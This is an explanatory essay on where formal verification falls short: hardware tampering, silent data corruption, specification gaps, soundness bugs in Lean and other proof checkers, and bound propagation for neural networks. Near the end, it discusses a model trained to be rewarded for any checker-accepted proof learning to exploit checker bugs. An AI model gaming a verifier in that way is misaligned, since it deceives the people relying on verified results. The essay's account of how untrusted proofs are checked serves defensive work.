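Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether inspectors can find such changes. One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another looked for differences between the layouts and electron microscope images of the manufactured chips (abstract, IACR 2022). The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, according to CASA's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

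All three misses were on the most advanced chip, which used a 28-nanometre process. Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations* reports that the software also wrongly flagged about 500 unchanged cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip. That is 13 or 14 false alarms for each real change. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

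Inspecting a chip for tampering requires an electron microscope, specialists and many hours of work. It also destroys the chip, so a company can inspect only a sample. If an attacker changed the masks, inspecting one chip may be enough to find the change, since every chip printed from those masks has it. But the company would learn little from it about chips printed from another set of masks.

Better microscopes may not solve the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a more robust method and found every change Puschner's team had made. But for all four manufacturing processes, they also found pairs of cells that look the same in the images but do different things. They showed that an attacker could use such pairs to build a backdoor into a small processor. Designers can identify the pairs in advance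 and avoid them with little loss of speed or increase in chip area. More elaborate imaging might also tell some of them apart, but using it on a whole chip would be expensive.

### Processors that give wrong answers

Manufacturing also produces faulty chips by accident. Factories test every chip, but some defects appear only with certain instructions, data or temperatures, and others develop after years of use. When a defective processor returns a wrong result without an error message, engineers call it silent data corruption.

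In 2021 engineers at Meta reported tracing missing database files to a single processor core. The core got many other calculations right, but it calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. A program that used this calculation to work out a file's size treated the file as empty and skipped it.

Google engineers reported in the same year that they found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Alibaba later tested more than a million processors and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 corrupted data. Graphics processors have the same problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them in 2024, it attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, not counting any errors that nobody noticed.

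Cloud companies look for faulty cores by running test programs on their servers, during normal work and while the machines are out of service. They can also run an important calculation on two different cores and compare the answers, which doubles the computation. Repeating it on the same core can miss errors. Google found one core that made matching mistakes when it encrypted and decrypted data. The data came back intact if that core did both, but any other core that tried to decrypt it produced gibberish.

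## Errors in the specification and outside the proof

A valid proof shows that a program meets its specification under certain assumptions. The program can still fail if the specification is wrong or leaves out a requirement, or if an assumption about the program's environment is false. The Spectre attack, for example, works because instruction-set specifications leave out timing. A proof checker can't detect such mistakes because it has no information about what people wanted or how the environment behaves.

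### A compression library with a proof

lean-zip is a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It uses the same format as zlib, a C library found in countless programs. Kim Morrison, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, ran the project with Anthropic's Claude from February to April 2026. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged pull requests.

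*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the main theorem, which is about what programmers call a round trip. Compressing any data smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) at any level and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original data.

De Moura says the size limit is a side effect of how the AI built the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. But the theorem as stated doesn't cover a 2 GiB file. In the slides for a talk a month later, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), he described the code as proved "For every possible input", which is more than the theorem shows. In a newer version, included in a Lean presentation from June, the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

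The round-trip property alone doesn't require compression. If the compressor and the decompressor both return their input unchanged, they satisfy the property but save no space. Smith used such a pair as the starting point for an AI coding experiment in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*.

Requiring the output to always be shorter than the input wouldn't help, because no compressor can achieve that. There are four possible inputs of two bits, but only three shorter strings: 0, 1 and the empty string. Two inputs would have to share an output, and the decompressor couldn't tell which one to return. Requiring the output to follow DEFLATE, the compression format that zlib uses, wouldn't help either, because DEFLATE lets a compressor store data uncompressed. Developers therefore usually measure compression on sample files.

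The round-trip theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, so it doesn't show that lean-zip can read files compressed by other programs or how it handles damaged files. Other results the project proved include round trips for raw DEFLATE and for the gzip format, and theorems about the checksum and about Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes. De Moura cites the fact that the Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite as evidence that it behaves like the original. In February the agents were still working on a faster version and a proof that it matches the first.

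### Fuzzing the verified library

In April 2026 the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes.me). The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used sanitizers to detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files based on known zlib flaws. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

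Both bugs involve a number in a ZIP file that gives the size of the compressed data. The archive parser, the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files, requested that many bytes from Lean's runtime without checking the number against the file's real size. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and make the program run out of memory and crash. The project had proved no theorems about the archive parser.

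A claimed size of 2^64 − 1 bytes caused a more dangerous failure. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum wraps around to 23, so it reserves 23 bytes and copies the file's contents past the end. This overflow was like the midpoint bug, but it was in C++ code that every Lean program relies on. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote. A size check in the archive parser would have stopped both attack files, but the runtime bug would have remained.

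Gopinathan considers the clean result for the verified code the more remarkable finding. It is hard to say how much of that result is due to the proofs. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and a sanitizer can't detect the error that the round-trip theorem rules out, which is a decompressor returning the wrong data.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers store copies of the same data and exchange messages to keep the copies consistent. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and specifications and running the systems with a fuzzer that duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors.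 When they found a bug in one system, they checked whether the others had it too.

| Location of the bugs | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Protocol for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper mentions four tool bugs at one point, but it lists and describes only three.

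Most bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data.

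Verdi could also crash in code that Coq had generated from the verified program. A recursive function ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof didn't cover memory use.

IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to recognise repeated requests. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply, and sends the request again, the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues turned the feature off by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. They added a comment to make the limit clear.

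In Chapar, a check in a sample client program tested the wrong variable, so it could never fail.

Two of the tool bugs combined to make IronFleet's build tool accept any program. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build tool stopped reading the output at an earlier message that listed no errors, so it missed the crash report and marked the program as verified. None of the three tool bugs was in the part that checks proofs.

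Fonseca and colleagues looked for errors in the verified systems' protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. A verified component can break a proved property only if it has a bug and a matching flaw in the specification or the tools hides it.

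A proof of the design alone gives less protection. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, which discusses the protocol that Verdi implements, the testing vendor Antithesis argues that programmers who write code from a formal specification can still introduce bugs through their own assumptions.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers at Stanford proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven, published an attack that worked on nearly every Wi-Fi device without violating either property.

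When the device receives the third message, it sends the fourth and then installs the key. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. The device then installs the same key again, which resets its packet counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

The reset matters because the device uses the key and the counter to generate a keystream, which is a string of bits. It combines the keystream with each packet by XOR (the result is 1 where the two bits differ). After the reset, it uses the same keystream again. Suppose the keystream is 1011 and the device sends 0110 and later 0011. The attacker sees 1101 and 1000. The XOR of these is 0101, which is also the XOR of the two original messages, because the keystream cancels out. An attacker who correctly guesses that one message was 0110 can then calculate that the other was 0011.

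The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem still holds. Its model covered how the two sides agree on a key but not what happens when a device installs it twice. Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable because they erased the key from memory after installing it, normally a sensible precaution, and then installed a key of all zeros the second time. Vendors fixed the problem by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for the patched protocol, using a model that includes reinstallation.

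### A proof that did not match its paper

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a proof in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

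Lean checked only the proof written in Lean, so no machine has checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper. Someone also has to read the theorem stated in Lean, including every definition it depends on, and confirm that it expresses the original problem. If it does, and Lean's check of the proof was correct, the problem is solved even if the paper contains errors.

### Writing specifications that people can check

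A short specification is easier to check by reading. CC cites an estimate that people can skip 95% to 99% of the material in a Lean project. The time saved is probably a smaller share, because definitions and theorem statements take longer to read per line than routine proof steps.

Even careful readers miss omissions, as the reviewer of the Heartbleed change did. Fonseca and colleagues were looking for mistakes in IronFleet's specification, but it wasn't obvious to them at first that the specification let a server carry out the same request twice.

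De Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification and proving that the fast version gives the same results. For binary search, the simple program could check each element in turn. Such a specification covers every result the program can return, so it leaves less room for omissions, but it doesn't cover speed or memory use.

The simple program can still be wrong if the standard is unclear. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes writing a decompressor from the standard alone and finding cases that the standard doesn't settle. Whoever writes a formal specification has to choose a behavior for each such case, and other programmers may choose differently.

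### Testing the specification

If a computer can run the specification, engineers can test it. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification of DEFLATE in Coq. No more authoritative formal description existed to prove it against, so Senjak tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard set of files for comparing compressors.

Amazon specifies Cedar, its language for access policies, in a Lean program about a tenth the size of the Rust program that customers use. According to de Moura, Amazon runs about 100 million random tests on both programs every night and compares the answers. A test takes 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust, so the run takes about 20 minutes of processor time. Amazon releases a new version only if the Lean program, the proofs and the tests are up to date. The proofs apply to the Lean program, and only the tests connect it to the Rust code. The tests can't reveal a misunderstanding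 that both programs share.

Tests can catch errors that a theorem allows. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder uses a table of numbered states. Each state gives a symbol to output and a range of possible next states, and the next few bits of the file select one from that range. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove that whenever the table-building function returns a table:

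- the table has the right number of states;
- each symbol has the number of states that its probability requires;
- every next state exists;
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states can lead there.

In an example with 16 states, the symbol B has five of them, which lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. Together these ranges cover every state once.

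These requirements are strong, but they don't determine the table. In the example, state 0 outputs A and state 3 outputs D. If we swap the contents of those two states, all four requirements still hold, but the decoder outputs D where it should output A. A function that never returns a table also satisfies the theorem. ImperialViolet used the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard as tests, and these would expose both errors.

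### Changing the program or the specification

Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that damages a program on purpose, for example by deleting a statement or changing a condition, and then runs the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. In three IronFleet functions, the tool needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that turned off the check for repeated requests and still passed verification. The researchers already knew about this omission, so finding an unknown one could take much longer.

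A person has to judge each change that passes, because specifications often leave choices open on purpose, as seL4's abstract specification does with thread priorities.

Engineers can also check a specification by changing it. If a proof still works after they delete a precondition, the original theorem was weaker than it needed to be. If they can prove both a postcondition and its opposite, the assumptions contradict each other and the proof is worthless. These checks are useful because AI models sometimes write weak specifications.

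### Stating the requirements a second time

Another way to find mistakes in a specification is to have someone else write it again, or to prove something about it that is easy to understand. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single "add 1" request could take the counter to any value. The proof made the missing requirement much easier to see than it was in the specification's text.

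Rabia, a protocol that lets servers agree on the order of requests, had already been formally verified with two tools, Ivy and Rocq. According to de Moura, researchers who rewrote it for Veil, a verifier built on Lean, found a discrepancy in the invariants that nobody had noticed with the other two tools.

A second version helps less if both authors misunderstand the requirements in the same way. This can easily happen if the same AI model writes both. When the versions conflict, someone still has to decide which one is right.

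### Extending the proof to more of the system

Engineers can also replace assumptions with proofs, as CompCert's developers did when they extended their proof to more of the front end. Of the three distributed systems, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and was the only one with no bugs in its connecting code.

Verification gets harder near the hardware. ImperialViolet describes an attempt to prove that fast assembly code for Arm processors does the same thing as functions in Lean, using Amazon's formal model of the processor. This worked for tiny functions, but one of the model's own small examples needed more memory than was available.

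Amazon is building a verified compiler for Trainium, its AI chip, and has written about 200,000 lines of Lean. The chip's instruction set changes several times a week during development, so the formal description has to change with it. De Moura says a complete proof from source program to machine code is still a long-term goal.

These proofs remove assumptions about the layers below the program, but they don't help if the specification at the top is wrong. They also need a formal description of each new layer, which can contain mistakes, as CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor did.

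Testing the places where verified and unverified code meet can take less effort. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, these places usually amounted to only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers' testing toolkit focuses on them and detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Because they designed the toolkit after finding those bugs, it would probably catch a smaller share in a new system.

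## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

Trust in a proof also depends on the program that checks it. Proof assistants have bugs like other software, and a bug in the code that checks proofs can lead the assistant to accept a false theorem. Designers therefore try to put all the code that determines whether a proof is valid into a small proof kernel.

### Why a small kernel should be enough

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime, and almost a century passed before Leonhard Euler found a factor, 641, in 1732. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying 641 by 6,700,417, without knowing how Euler found it.

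Proof assistants separate searching from checking in the same way. The part that searches for a proof can be huge and unreliable, and can include an AI model, but it has to give the kernel a complete proof in a very simple language. In Lean, a theorem is a type, like "whole number", and a proof is a value of that type. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. To prove that "p and q" implies "q and p", we write a function that takes such a pair and swaps its halves. The kernel checks that the function takes the first kind of pair and returns the second. If the search made a mistake, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof.

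Dafny and Verus have no such kernel, so their users have to trust the whole SMT solver.

### Why one proof of False is enough

Logicians write False for a statement that can't be true, such as 0 = 1. If a kernel accepts a single proof of False, anyone can use it to prove any statement, even a false one. Suppose we have proofs of both 0 = 1 and 0 ≠ 1. From 0 = 1 we can conclude "0 = 1 or there are only ten prime numbers", because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But we have also proved 0 ≠ 1, so the other half must be true, and there are only ten prime numbers.

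A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a false theorem, and people usually look for one by trying to prove False. Finding one doesn't make existing proofs wrong. Most never use the faulty code, and people can recheck them with the repaired kernel. The danger comes from a proof that a person or an AI system built to exploit the bug.

### Proofs that nobody can read

People can sometimes catch a false proof by reading it, but some proofs are now far too long for that. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the original has about 7,654 pages and the translation about 16 million lines.

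On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, describes where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At 1,200 lines a day, one person would need about 58 working years to read it. Alpöge acknowledges that the proof uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand.

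Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that checking a proof in Lean is, for now, as close as anyone can get to confirming it.

### AI models look for kernel bugs

The Lean developer Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and several turned up within a short time in Lean's kernel, other checkers for Lean, and other proof assistants.

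On 22 July Lean's developers repaired a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel accepted certain definitions that referred to an undefined variable. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug. A metaprogram is a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean builds the proof, and people use them to write proof-search commands. A malicious one already had simpler ways to cheat, such as adding a false theorem to Lean's list of accepted results without sending any proof to the kernel.

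### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

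Kumar's proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handles nested types. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, gives the example of a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. The definition is nested because "tree" appears inside "list". To check it, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, "list of trees", and defines the two types in terms of each other.

Suppose we replace the list with a box that takes two parameters, the type of its contents and a label that nothing in the box uses. When the kernel builds the auxiliary type "box of trees", the label disappears, so the kernel never checks it. An attacker can make the label an ill-typed expression, such as one that treats a number as a proof. The original definition still contains that expression, and the attacker can use the expression to prove False. Lean's normal front end would have rejected the label, but a metaprogram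 can send the definition straight to the kernel.

Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier fuzzed lean-zip, reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. An hour later, Lean's developers had a fix that makes the kernel check unused parameters too, and they released it the same day. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by skybrian, they describe the bug as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

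Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the label, but the proof exploited a separate, unrelated bug in it. When an expression extracted one part of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type, so it wrongly accepted the nonsense expression in Kumar's proof.

Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had recently become strong enough to find them.

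### More repairs in Lean 4.33

The developers then examined the kernel more closely. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 changes to the kernel and related code. Five repair soundness bugs, including the two from July. The last column of this table shows whether the bug also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources:

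| Cause of the bug | Affected comparator |
|---|---|
| Definitions that used undefined variables | no |
| Unused parameters in nested types | yes |
| A fault in the module system, which divides code into separate files | no |
| Expressions for the type of all propositions that the kernel didn't recognise | yes |
| Names that clashed with names the kernel uses internally | no |

The unrecognised expressions mattered because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. If the kernel wrongly treats a proposition as a type of data, an attacker may be able to prove that two different values are equal. Most of the other seven changes add checks that may stop bugs nobody has found yet.

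### A contradiction outside the kernel

A proof can also go wrong because of code outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an error in the function that cuts a piece out of a string. The function has a logical definition for use in proofs and a faster compiled version. When asked for one byte at a position far past the end of the string, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

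A Lean proof can use the compiled code through a command called `native_decide`, which runs a calculation and accepts the answer without the kernel repeating it. Trail of Bits found the error while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. It used the logical definition to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't. This contradiction gave a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long, compared with 13 million lines for Anthropic's genuine formalisation.

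The kernel had followed its rules. `native_decide` adds an axiom stating that the compiled code gave the right answer, and the kernel accepted that axiom as an assumption. Listing the proof's axioms would have shown one more than Lean's usual three. The error affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the first test version of 4.34 fixes it. Like the overflow in Lean's runtime, it shows why people should check which code a proof relies on as well as whether the kernel accepted it.

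### Older bugs in Isabelle

Lawrence Paulson created the proof assistant Isabelle in the 1980s with a kernel that doesn't have to store finished proofs. Only the kernel's code can create an object of type "theorem", so every theorem must come from its rules. This design protects against soundness bugs caused by errors in the proof search, but only if the kernel also handles definitions correctly.

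In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle's main logic accepted a circular definition. They declared a true-or-false constant c without defining it. They then defined a type T whose elements were "true" and c, and finally defined c as the statement "T has at least two different elements". If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle checked whether a constant's definition led back to itself through other constants, but not through types. The developers later extended the check to types.

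In both Isabelle and the Collatz case, the bug was in the code that admits new definitions, not in the rules for individual steps of reasoning. That code does complicated bookkeeping, so it is a natural place to look for bugs. Who can find them has changed, since Kunčar and Popescu specialised in Isabelle's foundations, whereas AI models now help people find such bugs in several proof assistants.

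### How to check a proof from an untrusted source

In May 2025 Rute (2025) argued that people needed a checker they could safely use on AI-generated proofs, proof bounties and gigantic libraries. Comparator now serves this purpose. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file.
2. Lean builds the untrusted proof and exports it as plain data, with no programs that could run during the check.
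3. Comparator confirms that the exported theorem is the one in the separate file and that it uses only permitted axioms.
4. One or more kernels check the exported proof.

A metaprogram can still affect what goes into the export, but it can't interfere with a kernel that runs later on the exported data. This separation defeats most of the tricks in the table above, but it didn't stop the Collatz proof, because the exported data included the faulty definition. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 therefore advise people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

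### Why agreement can mislead

Checking a proof with several kernels works well against accidental errors, because few errors get past every kernel if the kernels' faults are independent.

An attacker, however, can look for a bug in each kernel and combine the bugs in one proof that every kernel accepts, as in the Collatz proof. If finding a bug in one kernel takes ten days, adding a second kernel may raise the attacker's work only to 20 days, plus the time to combine the bugs. Kernels can also share a bug. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug with nested types as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

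If an AI model's training rewards every proof that a checker accepts, it also rewards exploiting bugs in the checker, so the model could behave like an attacker even if nobody intends to cheat. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug without being asked, and calls the claimed examples publicity stunts. But such rewards still make the independence assumption unsafe.

More kernels still help, since an attacker has to fool each one. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site run by Lean's developers, encourages people to write them. In late November it had 36 checkers, in languages including COBOL, Fortran and TeX, though some were versions of the same program. The arena ranks them first by how many of its 97 invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject.

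Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. This is good evidence that these two don't have the known kinds of bug, but an attacker can run the same public tests and look for a bug the tests miss.

### Checkers with their own proofs

A verified checker comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof covers bugs that nobody has thought to test for, so it protects against an attacker in a way that more test cases can't.

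Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. The checker was 20% to 50% slower, but because it is written in Lean, people can prove theorems about it. Proving it correct has taken years. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that an AI system was rumoured to have finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published the result.

Breitner began looking for a faster route on 30 July. He asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified each step in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Every Lean expression would stand for a set. When the checker simplified 2 + 2 to 4, for instance, it would also prove that the two expressions stand for the same set. These justifications would have guaranteed each accepted proof without a proof about the checker as a whole. The method worked on a sizeable part of mathlib but was too slow, and Breitner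 abandoned it after a few weeks.

He later created con-leche, a checker that has itself been proved correct, so it doesn't have to justify every step again each time it runs. The proof assumes that set theory has no contradictions. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Given that assumption, the proof also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed, which adding more kernels that follow the same rules could not do.

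Con-leche still has a trusted base, which includes Lean's compiler and runtime because Breitner wrote it in Lean. Both have had bugs. A bug in Lean's official kernel could also have let an error in con-leche's proof through if no other checker had checked the proof. Con-ron, a second checker with a correctness proof, is written in Rust and so depends on a different compiler.

### Rechecking the Riemann proof

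A day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. It applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November for any result that someone claims to have checked in Lean:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | It was already in mathlib, and experts had examined it |
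| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same export file |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels accepted the export, including con-leche and con-ron |

The proof has 17 million lines, but the statement takes only one, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. People therefore had very little to read apart from the definitions the statement uses. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also rebuilt the proof on an isolated machine and got a file byte-for-byte identical to the others. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes using 80 threads. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the use of `native_decide`.

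Lean4lean later accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's run of the official kernel on the full export was still going on 22 November. This is a minor gap, because the official kernel had already checked the modules one by one and the joint statement lists it among the programs that had accepted the export.

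Acceptance by con-leche and con-ron is the strongest evidence, because it doesn't depend on different kernels having different bugs. An undetected error would have to be in the short statement, the checkers' own proofs, or the compilers and machines that ran the checkers. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was about zero.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft that explains the proof's methods to other mathematicians.

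## Proving properties of neural networks

Proofs about ordinary programs use the fact that each line has a purpose. A neural network gives a prover much less to work with, because its behaviour depends on its weights. Training adjusts these automatically, and nobody can say what most of them are for. The code that runs the network is short and simple. It multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Engineers could prove that this code does its arithmetic correctly, but that wouldn't show that the network recognises a stop sign.

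The specification is an even bigger problem, because nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those grids of pixels that show a stop sign. Researchers therefore usually check only whether every input in a given region produces an output in a given set. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a particular photo of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. The set would contain every output that gives "stop sign" the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness. A proof covers every image in the region, but not a different photo of the same sign.

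Other networks do tasks that people can define without the network, so they have better specifications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A network that looks up records in a database must predict each record's position to within a stated error. One that predicts settings for a power grid must nearly satisfy the power-flow equations.

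### Bounds for a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

We want to know how large y can be. Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs by passing limits on its inputs through each layer. The simplest version uses ranges, as a simple abstract interpreter does:

1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2.
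2. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2.
3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 4.

The limit of 4 is correct but loose, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1.

A better version records how each value depends on the inputs. ReLU isn't a straight line, so the verifier replaces it with a line that is never below it. For z between −2 and 2, the line ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2 works, and it touches ReLU at both ends. Using it for both units gives

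y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which can't happen when only ranges are tracked. Researchers call bounding ReLU with linear functions a linear relaxation. In general, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Larger networks also need lines below ReLU, because a later layer may multiply a unit's output by a negative weight. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), but some values of α give tighter final limits. α,β-CROWN, currently the leading verifier, adjusts α for each unit by gradient descent, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

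### Splitting into cases

The relaxation loses precision only where a unit's input could have either sign. If we know the sign, ReLU(z) is exactly z or exactly 0. Splitting on the signs of both sums gives four cases:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |

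So y is at most 2. This limit is exact, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2.

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas and splits only where the limits are too loose. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 2.5. The relaxation gives a limit of 3, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If the sum is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, which finishes that branch. If the sum is positive, the relaxation of h₂ still gives a limit of 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and both new branches give a limit of 2. The proof needs three cases instead of four. To prove that y is at most 3.5, the verifier wouldn't need to split.

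In the worst case, each unit whose sign is uncertain doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification is still possible in practice because most regions are small and many units keep the same sign throughout them. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers, to avoid exploring the same impossible combination of signs twice.

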